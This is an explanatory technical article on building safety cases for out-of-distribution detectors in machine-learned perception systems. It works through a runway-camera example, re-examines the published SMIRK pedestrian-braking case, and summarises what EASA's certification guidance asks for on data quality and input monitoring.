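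They also have to check that nobody is relying on the detector informally. If the designers drop a weather check because "the detector will catch fog", they have taken credit for the detector without evidence. The same is true if pilots watch the approach less closely because they expect the detector to warn them. Hawkins and colleagues advise designers to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automatic system too readily, wherever a human provides the fallback.

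Finding gaps requires the least evidence, because people look at every flagged image and decide what to do about it. Hodge and colleagues describe how developers can run a detector during model development, study the images it flags, and then collect more data or narrow the ODD. The evidence is a log of the gaps the developers found and closed. An empty log doesn't show that the data is complete, because the detector may not respond to a missing condition. Hodge and colleagues also suggest using the frequency and accuracy of detections as a criterion for releasing the software. That goes beyond finding gaps, because the release decision then depends on how many abnormal inputs the detector misses.

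The published results don't support any numerical credit for the four-number runway detector on ordinary images, where it caught barely more errors than random rejection would have. It did catch every error under Gaussian noise, so it might be a useful extra safeguard against noisy cameras if a looser threshold would let it accept ordinary images and still reject noisy ones.

### Why an accurate detector can leave a system unsafe

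The review by Hodge and colleagues surveys how OOD detection can support safety arguments, from specification to service. It sorts dozens of techniques by the stage at which developers can use them and by the claim they might support, such as the completeness of the training data. It does not determine how much test data each use requires, so a team can use it to find candidate techniques but has to plan the tests itself.

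The review's most important warning is against judging how safely a detector will operate from its recall or accuracy. Hodge and colleagues found that some researchers do this, and treat "in distribution" as if it meant "safe". If one approach in a thousand is abnormal, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate but gives no protection. A detector that catches 99% of abnormal inputs may still miss the 1% on which the network draws its box around a taxiway.

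Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless. Hodge and colleagues point out that a shift may even be beneficial, as when a medical training set deliberately over-represents a minority group. But a system that happens to work outside its ODD still has no safety case there, because the developers' safety argument covers only the conditions they stated.

Most OOD research examines only the effect on the learned component. A safety case must also trace how a missed detection or an alarm affects the rest of the system, including the other instruments, the pilot and the fallback. This analysis has to cover timing, but Hodge and colleagues found very few papers that reported a detector's running time, and even fewer that considered the worst case.

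Hodge and colleagues recommend setting measurable requirements, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". The requirement must also name the abnormal inputs that the detection rate applies to.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS divides the assurance of a learned component into six stages. At the end of each, developers fill in a template argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing claims and evidence as a diagram. Borg and colleagues note that the whole process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) is a later journal account of AMLAS and reports its use in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

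In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues treat input monitoring as part of deploying the main model. But a detector that learns from data is a second learned component, so it needs its own pass through the AMLAS stages. The stages fit such a detector imperfectly because they were written mainly for supervised learning, in which every training example has a correct answer. A detector trained only on normal images has no examples of what it should reject.

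In **Stage 1 (scope)**, the developers describe the system and its surroundings, then assign the detector its share of the system's safety requirements. The detector's requirement doesn't mention any algorithm at this point. It might be to warn the crew within one second when fog hides the runway. If a conventional weather check already handles reported fog, the detector's share can be smaller. AMLAS assumes that the system-level requirements are correct, so the developers have to justify them elsewhere. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE, an eight-stage process for whole systems, at a higher level than AMLAS.

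In **Stage 2 (requirements)**, the developers turn the detector's share into measurable limits on performance and robustness. For most models, robustness means giving the right answer despite changes in the input. A detector has to ignore harmless changes, such as a new airport, and react to harmful ones, so the requirement should list both. Hawkins and colleagues suggest validating requirements by simulating a system that meets them. The team could simulate landings with missed detections and false alarms at exactly the permitted rates. If the simulated aircraft has too many dangerous approaches, the limits are too loose.

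In **stage 3 (data)**, the developers write data requirements under the four criteria described earlier, build the development, internal test and verification sets, and justify every shortfall in writing. The relevance criterion needs adapting because shifted images are often deliberately chosen from outside the ODD, so normal and shifted images need separate requirements. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect verification data to look for realistic ways to make the component fail. They also want this data kept from the developers, because it is always possible to find a model that handles one known example without handling others like it.

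**Stage 4: learning.** The developers fit the detector, set its threshold and test it on the internal test set. They record their decisions in a development log. One of the sample entries from Hawkins and colleagues is for a threshold chosen to keep the number of false positives below a limit. The developers should also record how many versions they tried and rejected, so that reviewers can judge how much of the final result might be luck.

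Stage 5 is verification, in which independent testers carry out at least one verification activity for every safety requirement. The degree of independence depends on how critical the component is, and ranges from separate data to separate teams or organisations. A detector that earns numerical credit therefore needs testers with greater independence than one that only finds gaps. Requirements can also be verified by formal proof. For the four-number detector, simple arithmetic proves that an all-black image triggers the alarm, provided the lower brightness limit is above zero. Proofs about large neural networks usually cover only tiny changes to individual pixels, so they provide little evidence about how the networks behave in rain.

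**Stage 6: deployment.** The developers install the detector on the aircraft's own hardware and test the whole system in realistic scenarios. They can also run it alongside an existing system without letting it control anything. They must predict how the detector will fail, design a response, and keep checking the detector's assumptions in service. Another learned detector would be a poor way to do these checks because it would need checking too. Instead, the developers can simply compare alarm rates between airports and feed in a stored abnormal image before each flight to confirm that the detector flags it.

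AMLAS gives a team a thorough list of tasks and documents, but it can't supply the missing sample of abnormal inputs. A team could complete all six stages without learning whether the detector reacts to construction vehicles, unless the requirements included them.

### Templates for a system with a monitor

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) starts from the architecture instead of the development process. The report, for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, includes a template for a learned sensor with a safety monitor. The monitor consists of guards that detect trouble and recovery functions that bring the system back to safety. An environment guard checks the inputs, a health guard checks the learned component's internal state, and a behaviour guard checks whether the component's inputs and outputs stay within set limits.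 Most OOD detectors are environment guards.

In their example, Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards because the system needs more confidence in the guards than in the sensor, and a learned guard may be impossible to verify fully. The four-number detector comes close to this, since its only learned parts are a few curves and limits, but an autoencoder does not. The template's advice for teams that use a learned guard anyway is to restrict it to algorithms that people can verify, or to argue from its measured reliability instead of its correctness. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that testing guards that detect subtle changes will take more diverse data, and possibly more data, than testing the model.

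The two methods work well together. The monitor template connects the detector to the sensor and the fallback, and AMLAS supplies the detailed argument for a detector that learns from data. The template is also better at exposing faults in the combined system, such as an oversensitive guard that makes the wider system unsafe.

### Putting defeaters to work

The templates use Assurance 2.0, a method in which developers write reasons for doubt, called defeaters, into the argument. Each defeater is a separate item in the diagram, and developers have to answer it or leave it visible. In AMLAS, developers instead record assumptions and uncertainties alongside the claims.

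Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim without showing it to be false. Suppose the developers claim that the detector catches at least 95% of approaches in thick fog, because it missed none of 59 independent test cases. If it then misses 4 of 20 real foggy approaches, that rebuts the claim, since a detector that catches at least 95% would miss 4 or more out of 20 less than 2% of the time. If a reviewer instead discovers that all 59 cases used artificial fog, that undercuts the claim, because the detector may still work in real fog but the tests are no longer a good reason to think so.

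Bloomfield and colleagues list several ways to respond: collect more or better evidence, simplify the design, narrow the claim, or change the argument. Here, the developers could record real foggy approaches. They could also limit the claim to artificial fog, but the landing system would then need another safeguard for real fog. Or they could change the argument to rely on the reported visibility, which would probably take the least work where airports report it reliably.

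Some doubts will remain. Bloomfield and colleagues keep one in their diagram because evidence from repeated tests may not be enough to remove it. They describe calculating confidence from such doubts as a research topic, and expect a qualitative judgement in many cases. A reviewer should therefore be wary of a precise confidence figure for the whole argument, even if the individual test results have exact bounds.

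The people who built the detector are poorly placed to think of its defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops with outside experts to find defeaters. They also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. For the runway detector, someone outside the team could use only the team's test results to try to argue that the detector will miss the next serious camera fault.

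### When the detector and the model fail together

A detector is of little use if it fails on the same inputs as the model. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of two cameras that each find 85% of vehicles. If their misses are independent, both miss about 2% of vehicles (0.15 × 0.15). If they miss the same vehicles, both miss 15%. Likewise, suppose that on foggy approaches a model fails 2% of the time and its detector fails 5% of the time. Both fail on 0.1% of these approaches if their failures are independent, but on as many as 2% if they are not.

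The model and the detector can fail on the same inputs because they share data, as when wet runways are missing from both training sets, or because they share features. Hodge and colleagues call a detector that is part of the model a "filter" and one built around it a "wrapper". A filter's performance is tightly coupled to the model's, while a wrapper can be more independent, although it is often specific to one model. They also warn that objects with different meanings can have similar textures or shapes, so a model that misclassifies a canal as a runway may give the detector features that look like a runway's.

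The model and the detector can use separate algorithms and still share a camera. If the camera freezes and keeps sending its last good frame, the model returns an old position, and a detector that scores single images finds nothing wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend giving the guard a different type of input and running it on a different computer. If that is impractical, the developers have to justify how much dependence remains and account for it when they state their confidence.

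To test for shared failures, developers should record the results of both components for every image. They can then compare the share of model errors that trigger an alarm with the share of correct outputs that do. In the runway study by Dario and colleagues, the OOD detector's published results give:

| Corruption | Model errors that triggered an alarm | Correct outputs that triggered an alarm |
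| --- | --- | --- |
| Light brightness change | 85% | 80% |
| Light fog | 37% | 41% |
| Light defocus blur | 30% | 35% |
| Moderate frosted blur | 15% | 22% |

In three of the four rows, the detector was less likely to raise an alarm when the network was wrong than when it was right. With only 79 runways, differences this size could be due to chance, and they don't show the cause. But they don't support a claim that the detector detects the network's errors, and reporting only a high overall alarm rate would have hidden this.

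A more direct test is to create a shared gap. The developers remove every wet runway from both training sets, retrain both components and test them on wet runways. If the model's error rate rises and the detector's alarm rate does not, the detector gives no protection against that gap. They can then put the wet runways back into the model's data only, to see how much of the problem came from the model. For shared hardware and software, they can inject faults such as a frozen frame, swapped colour channels or an incorrect resize. These tests cover only the causes someone thought of, so the developers should first list everything the two components share.

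### Changes that reopen the case

Under AMLAS, developers repeat the deployment stage each time they update the component. They may have to repeat earlier stages too, depending on what changed.

| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | Work to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained model | Every result about model errors, and all detector results if it uses the model's features | Run both components on the test sets again, and refit and recalibrate a feature-based detector |
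| New camera or image processing | Any result that depends on how images look | Record approaches with both cameras, compare the scores, then recalibrate and retest |
| Wider ODD | Coverage counts, the false-alarm rate and the list of shifts | Test the model in the new conditions before treating them as normal, then refit the detector |
| Higher threshold | Limits on missed detections | Recalculate them from stored scores |
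| Lower threshold | Limits on false alarms and on harm from the fallback | Recalculate the rates and test the fallback again |

Moving the threshold takes the least work because the scores stay the same. Raising the threshold can only reduce false alarms, so an existing upper limit on them still holds. But if the developers choose the new threshold after seeing the verification results, they need fresh verification data.

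A wider ODD can turn out-of-distribution test cases into normal data. If the airline starts to allow landings at dusk, the detector must accept the dusk images it previously had to reject. Its old detection rate for dusk images then becomes its false alarm rate for them.

Retraining can create extra work even if the new model is better. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that, for one type of learned confidence score, any change to the model means recalibrating the threshold, which may be impractical for some uses. They also want developers to weigh the risk of an update against the risk of leaving a known fault in place.

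According to Hodge and colleagues, out-of-distribution detections in service may lead the team to retrain the model and the detector and to update the safety case, including the ODD. The team should check the alarm rate for both sudden jumps and slow trends.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest introducing a change on a few vehicles in a fleet first. Several versions may then be in service at once, and the operator has to keep their results separate. A clean audit of 1,497 inputs supports a limit of 0.2% for a single version. If the inputs were split evenly between two versions, the audit supports a limit of only 0.4% for each.

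## A published safety case examined: the SMIRK pedestrian braking system

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so outsiders seldom learn how much data supports a detector. Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for SMIRK, a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians, along with its code and test results. Their tables are detailed enough for readers to redo the counts, and in a few places doing so leads to different conclusions.

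SMIRK runs only in a commercial driving simulator. Its operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately small: a rural road through green fields in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The Swedish research institute RISE, which maintains the code, forbids its use in real vehicles. The safety case covers only the machine-learned part and assumes that the rest of the car's development meets ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles.

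### An alarm that cancels the braking

When the radar detects something the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a neural network that draws boxes around pedestrians. If the network draws a box, the OOD detector checks it. A few fixed rules then filter out impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes.

An alarm from the detector cancels the automatic braking and leaves the driver in control. This is meant to prevent "ghost braking", when the car brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian. For the runway camera, a needless alarm causes a go-around, but here it stops the car from automatically braking for a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues accept this risk based on their hazard analysis. They rate a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake to prevent a collision.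 Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

The detector is an autoencoder that compresses its input by about 97%, to 1,024 numbers. It raises an alarm if the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. When Borg and colleagues first fed it the whole image, the error reacted to nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone or a cube changed it too little because most of the image was background. They then tried three ways of cropping the image around the network's bounding box, and stretching the contents of the box to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked best. As a result, the detector can only score objects that the network has already classified as a person, and it no longer checks for weather conditions such as heavy fog.

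The SMIRK developers set the threshold so that the detector rejects roughly as many validation images as there are outliers in the validation set. The only outliers in the development data were cylinders, which made up 0.23% of the images. At that rate, the 27,843 validation images would contain about 64 cylinders, from two or three scenarios. With this threshold, the detector wrongly rejects about one pedestrian for every cylinder it accepts. Unlike the conformal rule described earlier, this method does not use a target for false alarms.

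### 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 without

The simulator's catalogue supplied eight human figures and five basic shapes. Each figure appears in 616 scenarios, which combine four walking speeds with different distances, angles and directions. Each shape appears in only 20 scenarios, crossing from the left or right at one of ten distances, always at right angles to the road and at 4 metres per second. All five shapes are grey, according to AI Sweden's *SMIRK Dataset* page, where partner organisations can request the images.

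| Dataset | Pedestrians | Shapes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | Man in casual clothes, man in business clothes, woman in business-casual clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

No figure or shape appears in more than one dataset. A good test needs this separation by type, and few published studies achieve it. Engineers who had no part in developing the network led the verification.

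The results for the pedestrian network already show the benefit. Borg and colleagues chose its confidence threshold to keep false detections below 0.1% of images on the development data, where cylinders were the only shapes. The rate was 0.42% on the internal test data, which had spheres and cones. The network had learned to ignore cylinders, but not grey shapes in general.

### Results on the verification data

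The next table gives the main results. A detection counts as false if the network's box overlaps the true box by less than half, or if there is no pedestrian.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With the detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% of images | 330 (0.21%) | 23 (0.015%) |
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% of images | 96.1% | 94.4% |
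| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% of images | 165 (0.18%) | 2,927 (3.2%) |
| Five-frame windows with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector rejected every shape the network had mistaken for a person. The 23 remaining false detections are badly placed boxes around real pedestrians.

One of the paper's tables lists 2,972 missed pedestrians within 50 m, but the correct number is 2,927, which is the original 165 misses plus the 2,762 correct detections that the detector removed at that distance. The 2,972 figure belongs to the 80 m range, where the network alone missed 210.

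The last row has two limits because the paper is inconsistent. Under the written requirement, at most 1% of five-frame sequences may contain two or more frames in which the system misses a pedestrian, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. SMIRK would meet both limits without the detector, but with the detector it meets only the 3% limit.

SMIRK meets its limit on false detections only with the detector, so the safety case includes the detector's effect in its figures. But that limit is a share of all test images, so the result depends on how many shapes the testers included. With a third as many shape scenarios, the network would have produced about 125 false detections, or 0.08%, and would have passed without the detector.

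### The construction worker

The detector's 2,762 wrongful rejections are very unevenly spread. The table shows missed pedestrians at all distances.

| Pedestrian | Misses, network alone | Misses with the detector | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |

Borg and colleagues report the last row as the result for male pedestrians, but the construction worker is the only adult man in the verification data, so the row describes him alone. He accounts for 92% of the wrongful rejections, although the network itself recognised him very well.

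The most likely explanation for the increase is that the autoencoder learned from only three people, all in office or casual clothes, so it may rebuild images of a construction worker badly. This is an inference, since Borg and colleagues don't discuss the increase. None of the three verification figures appeared in the development data, yet the detector hardly ever rejected the woman in business clothes, who probably looks more like the training figures. The worker's outfit may also be hard to rebuild however often the autoencoder has seen it. Retraining the autoencoder with images of the worker, then testing it on a different worker, would help to separate the two explanations.

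Whether these rejections are errors depends on what the detector is for. SMIRK's detector must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. The worker may not resemble that data, but he is a real pedestrian inside the ODD, and the network handles him correctly. A detector that rejects unfamiliar inputs therefore makes the car less safe for him.

The 3.2% average also obscures a probable breach of the requirement in the worker's scenarios. All the wrongful rejections happened within 50 m. Each figure appears in the same 616 scenarios, so about 30,700 of the images within 50 m should come from the worker's scenarios. His 2,546 extra misses are about 8.3% of those, above the 7% limit. A separate requirement is that SMIRK recognise pedestrians within 50 m whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they call the most troublesome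 group, and found that SMIRK met them, but the worker is more troublesome when the detector is switched on.

Neither the internal test nor the system tests revealed this problem. In the internal test, the detector added only 20 misses within 50 m, because both figures wore clothes much like those in the training data. The system tests ran the whole car through 25 pedestrian scenarios, and SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in every one. Only four of those scenarios included the construction worker, which is too few to expose a fault of this size.

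Three unseen figures are also too few to show how common the problem is. If one of the three causes frequent rejections, the share among all unseen appearances could be up to 86% at 95% confidence. Each rejection matters more because SMIRK ignores an object for the rest of the encounter after a single alarm, a rule Borg and colleagues call "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". The safety case should therefore state how many pedestrians the detector rejects at least once before braking begins, but the published results count only frames and short windows.

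### No detection below ten metres

During development, the autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range. Borg and colleagues compared cut-offs at 10, 20 and 30 metres. Excluding more of the close images made the detector more accurate but left more of the road unprotected. They chose 10 metres, so SMIRK does not use the detector for anything closer.

At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, so the detector normally has time to check an object before it comes within 10 metres. At closing speeds below 9 km/h, an object is already within 10 metres when it reaches the four-second limit, so the detector gives no protection against ghost braking. The same is true at any speed if something enters the road just in front of the car.

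Borg and colleagues attribute the weakness to limited training data, since the vast majority of their images show pedestrians further away. The gap came from the data requirements, which covered only distances from 10 to 100 metres. A simulator can produce close-up images with little effort, so the team could have tested this explanation by generating more and retraining. Extra pedestrian images would help less if the cause is instead that a large, plain grey surface is easy to reconstruct.

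### How many tests of rejection the case contains

The detector rejected every shape, so the formula for zero misses gives an upper bound on its miss rate. As with the runway images, the bound depends on what counts as one test.

The verification data has 6,172 images without a pedestrian. Counting them all would give a bound of 0.05%, but most come from pedestrian scenarios and show an empty road. Subtracting the totals for the three human figures leaves exactly 1,000 images for the cubes and pyramids, or 25 per scenario.

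The detector scores only what the network has boxed, so not all of those 1,000 images reached it. Subtracting the false detections on people from the total leaves 456 images in which the network detected a shape as a person. Borg and colleagues mention pyramids but not cubes when they describe these errors, so the network apparently detected cubes as people rarely or never. If so, it detected a person in about nine out of ten pyramid images, and the detector had hardly any cubes to reject.

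| What counts as one test | Tests without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate (95% confidence) | Claim it would support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An image of a shape | 1,000 | 0.3% | The network and detector together reject further images from the same crossings |
| An image of a shape that the network mistook for a person | 456 | 0.7% | The detector rejects further images from the same crossings |
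| A scenario | 40 | 7% | SMIRK rejects cubes and pyramids in new crossings |
| A scenario with a pyramid | 20 | 14% | The detector rejects pyramids in new crossings |
| A kind of shape | 2 | 78% | SMIRK rejects other kinds of object |
| A kind of shape that fooled the network | 1 | 95% | The detector rejects other kinds of object that fool the network |

The first two bounds are unreliable because they treat neighbouring frames of one crossing as independent. The scenario counts are more reasonable for a narrow claim about these shapes. Strictly, they require scenarios drawn at random, but Borg and colleagues used a regular grid of distances and directions. The grid is probably better than a random sample for this purpose, because so little else varies in the simulator.

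The hazard analysis, however, concerns ghost braking in general, and the paper's examples of ghosts are an animal and a traffic cone. Evidence for a claim about such objects has to be counted in kinds of object, and two kinds are very little evidence. Adding the spheres and cones from the internal test would raise the number of kinds that fooled the network to three and lower the bound to 63%, but the developers could see those results while still working on the system. The system tests add 13 more scenarios with shapes, and none led to ghost braking, but they use the same four shapes.

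### What simulated counterexamples can support

Borg and colleagues list this weakness, the limited validity of simulated negative examples, among their main lessons. A simulated scene contains only what someone has scripted, and its background hardly varies apart from moving clouds. Cameras on a real road would record signs, animals, shadows and litter without anyone planning it. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how to specify requirements for negative examples when all the data comes from a simulator. They also gave every shape the same simple radar signature, and acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results.

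The case supports the modest conclusion that, within its simulated ODD, SMIRK recognises most pedestrians and, beyond 10 metres, its detector rejects the few grey shapes that the network mistakes for people. The longest measured processing time was 52 milliseconds, within the 100 that the requirement allows. The case also shows that a team outside the University of York can carry out the whole AMLAS process and publish all the evidence. AI Sweden goes too far in calling the safety argument and its evidence "proof" that the component has achieved its safety goals. The paper claims only that the evidence is sufficient for the stated ODD, and even that is doubtful for the construction worker.

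The team needed more kinds of object that fool the network, rather than more scenarios with cubes and pyramids, which would have added little. They could have run a large library of 3D models through the network, kept those it mistook for pedestrians, and tested the detector on a random sample of them. If the detector rejected all 14 kinds in a sample of that size, they could claim that it catches at least 80% of the kinds in the library that fool the network. Statues, scarecrows and life-size advertisements would be good candidates for the library, because they resemble people far more than a pyramid does.

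To address the false alarms, the detector's training data needed more varied clothing, body shapes and close-up views, and the verification data needed several new figures in work clothes instead of one. Recordings from a real rural road would also have helped, even without any braking. The team could have run the network and detector on them, counted how often the network boxed something that was not a person, and recorded what each object was and whether the detector rejected it.

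## What certifiers and standards ask for

SMIRK never needed a certificate because it runs only in a simulator. An airline needs approval to land with the runway camera, and the company applying for it must convince an authority that its data is good enough. Authorities and standards bodies broadly ask for representative data, a way to handle unsuitable inputs, and monitoring after release. None of the texts discussed here specifies how many images or test cases are enough, so applicants must propose and defend a number. Aviation has the most detailed guidance.

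### The status of EASA's documents

The main text is the second issue of EASA's concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 systems assist people, and level 2 systems work in a team with them. Several later documents build on it:

| Document | Published | Status in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| NPA 2025-07, a proposal for general rules on trustworthy AI | 10 November 2025 | Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses |
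| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | 3 June 2026 | Draft, with comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| Second rule proposal, for individual areas of aviation | Planned for 2026 | Still to come |

EASA (2026) gave the publication dates in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported the status of the two rule proposals. The second proposal matters because it will connect the general specifications to the rules for particular areas, such as aircraft certification. *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (Unmanned Airspace) describes the first proposal as covering levels 1 and 2. When EASA (2026) opened the consultation, it explained that proposed Issue 3 adds level 3, advanced automation, in which a person may supervise from a distance or not be present.

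Issue 2 isn't law, and EASA warns that following it does not guarantee approval, but it can become binding within a single project. EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, which records how EASA and the applicant settle an open question. EASA can also impose a special condition, an extra requirement for a design feature that existing rules don't cover. In its 2023 AI roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects in this way.

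EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, make Issue 2 the basis for the new rules. The objectives in Issue 2 are therefore a good guide to what an applicant will have to show, though the wording may change.

EASA also expects some of the methods to come from industry standards. The aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have a joint working group on machine learning, G-34/WG-114, whose main project is ARP6983/ED-324. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists the group among EASA's partners. An industry standard can be used to show compliance only once the authority accepts it, so an applicant who wants to use ARP6983/ED-324 should first agree with EASA on the edition and any extra conditions.

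### Which detectors EASA will accept at first

Aviation engineers give each piece of software or hardware a development assurance level, from A for items whose failure could be catastrophic to E for items with no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept machine-learned components only if they contain no items at level A or B. It sets this limit in MOC-SA-01-1, a "means of compliance" (MOC), which is a suggested way to meet an objective. For example, the runway camera could not be the only source of position for an automatic landing if an error could cause a crash.

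Adding a detector does not get around this limit. In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes develop an item to a lower level if an independent item protects against its errors. EASA doesn't allow such reductions between items inside one "AI/ML constituent", its term for a machine-learned component with its supporting software and hardware. The detector therefore can't justify a lower level for the runway network if both belong to the same constituent. Separate constituents may have different levels.

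EASA sets a stricter limit on unsupervised learning, in which the training data has no labels. For now, it restricts such learning to level D, for items whose failure has only minor effects, partly because performance on new data is harder to guarantee without labels. An autoencoder trained on normal images learns without labels, so this limit probably applies to any constituent that contains one. A classifier trained on labelled normal and abnormal images would avoid the limit, but it may be worse at recognising faults nobody listed. Fixed thresholds for brightness and edges might also avoid it, if the applicant can persuade EASA to treat them as conventional software.

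EASA also rejects online learning, so a detector can't adjust to new airports while in service. Developers have to recalibrate it on the ground and treat the result as a new version.

### Complete and representative data

Under objective DA-03, applicants define the parameters of the ODD. EASA distinguishes the ODD of the machine-learned constituent from the operational domain, which is the set of conditions in which the whole system works. The ODD can be narrower. The landing system might operate in rain even though the network handles only dry weather, because other instruments take over when it rains.

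The ODD parameters can include properties of the sensor, and EASA's examples are brightness, contrast and the blur caused by vibration. Developers can set a limit on blur, test the network up to that limit and measure blur in every image. An image that exceeds the limit is then outside the ODD, and there is no need to decide whether it is "unlike the training data". The four-number detector checks brightness directly, but it would need a proper measure of blur, since moderate frosted blur hardly affected it.

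Objective DA-04 covers the quality of the data: its origin, accuracy, labels, completeness, representativeness, and the independence of the training, validation and test sets. Applicants then collect the data (DM-01), split it into the three sets (DM-06) and verify it (DM-07). In EASA's terms, developers use validation data to choose between models and test data for the final check. The coverage counts and collection log described earlier address most of these objectives, but three points need care.

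*Completeness.* EASA says applicants must assess completeness case by case, with several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement (MOC DM-07-1). It suggests dividing the ODD into cells, as in the coverage counts, and counting the data points in each. It also suggests principal component analysis, which reduces each data point to two or three numbers so that people can look for gaps in a plot. EASA expects the points to fill the whole plot evenly. That suits a training set in which developers deliberately include many rare conditions, but a sample of real approaches will form dense clusters because some conditions are much more common than others.

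*Representativeness.* The data must follow the right distribution, and applicants must sample it independently (MOC DM-07-2). EASA asks for completeness and representativeness in all three sets, so a training set with extra wet runways needs a written justification. For simple parameters such as altitude, EASA suggests standard statistical tests, including the chi-squared test. Applicants should choose the test beforehand, to avoid picking one that gives the answer they want. With a large dataset, they should also report the size of any mismatch.

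For images, EASA suggests a discriminator that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it is in distribution. This probability should be high for data from the right distribution and low for other data. EASA notes that this is easy to check because the data needs no labels. The check is easy only for normal data, because testers still have no representative sample of abnormal data.

*Independence.* For safety-related systems, the test set must share no data point with the other two sets (MOC DM-07-5). Nearly identical images can satisfy this rule, because two video frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are different data points even though the aircraft has moved only 2.3 metres between them. Applicants should split the data by runway, as Dario and colleagues did, and explain why. EASA also says the test set should ideally consist of real data, supplemented with synthetic data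 where appropriate. The runway study would fall short of this because all its images were synthetic.

Stefani and colleagues point to two further objectives, DM-08 and LM-16, which require applicants to show that they have verified the whole ODD and left no safety gaps. In a later paper, they conclude that no published process yet satisfies the requirements for completeness and representativeness together. The closest precedent they cite for representativeness is ForMuLA, a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, which assessed representativeness as part of a complete toolchain.

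### What MLEAP found about measuring data quality

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods for these objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. In May 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues summarised the results in *MLEAP*.

They identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether data is complete and representative, and sorted them into three groups: technical requirements that shape the ODD, steps in the development process, and other aspects of data quality. After reviewing more than 80 references, they tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, then larger ones, and finally three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions, finding damage on aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones.

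No method isolated even a few of the factors. Galibert and colleagues call the results "fuzzy" and say they need rigorous expert analysis. Most of the methods had been designed for other purposes, and those for speech data gave no useful results. The researchers were more positive about the methods for tables and images, dismissed few methods, and concluded that an applicant should combine several.

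They recommend using both the ODD, which specifies the data to collect, and the trained model, whose errors show what the data lacks. An applicant could therefore submit coverage counts for the ODD parameters, counts of feature clusters, and a list of gaps found by studying the model's errors. If none of these shows a gap, an expert still has to judge whether there is one that all three methods fail to detect.

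### Detecting unsuitable inputs in flight

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) explains why the data requirements lead to a requirement for monitoring. It describes an earlier joint project by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean on a network that detects other aircraft, and it calls a check that inputs fit the right distribution "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on new data. If tests show a 1% error rate on clear-day approaches, the error rate in fog is still unknown, so the system needs some way to tell clear days from fog.

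EASA's concept paper has several objectives for this:

| Clause | What the applicant must provide | Relevant evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DA-02 | Written requirements for monitoring the ODD, detecting out-of-distribution inputs and recording data | The detector's requirement, with limits on missed detections and false alarms |
| MOC-SA-01-3 | A response to inputs from outside the ODD or the operational domain | Tests of the detector together with its fallback |
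| EXP-05 | Monitoring of both the range and the distribution of the inputs | Calibration record and results for each shift |
| EXP-04, EXP-06 and EXP-07 | A measure of confidence, and monitoring of outputs and confidence | Share of model errors that raised an alarm |
| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Recording of the monitoring results and operational data | Field audit plan |

MOC-SA-01-3 does not prescribe a monitoring technique. EASA says that monitoring can be relatively simple for inputs with few dimensions but much more complicated for images, where an out-of-distribution discriminator "could be envisaged". An applicant can therefore use the simple rules described earlier where they apply, and use the image detector only for conditions that no other instrument measures.

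EXP-05 covers both range and distribution, and a detector that scores single images meets only part of it. Detecting a change in the mix of conditions requires comparing data across many flights, which the operator can do on the ground. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) presents a method for deriving the ODD's boundary from data. The same boundary can then be used as a monitor in service and as evidence for certification.

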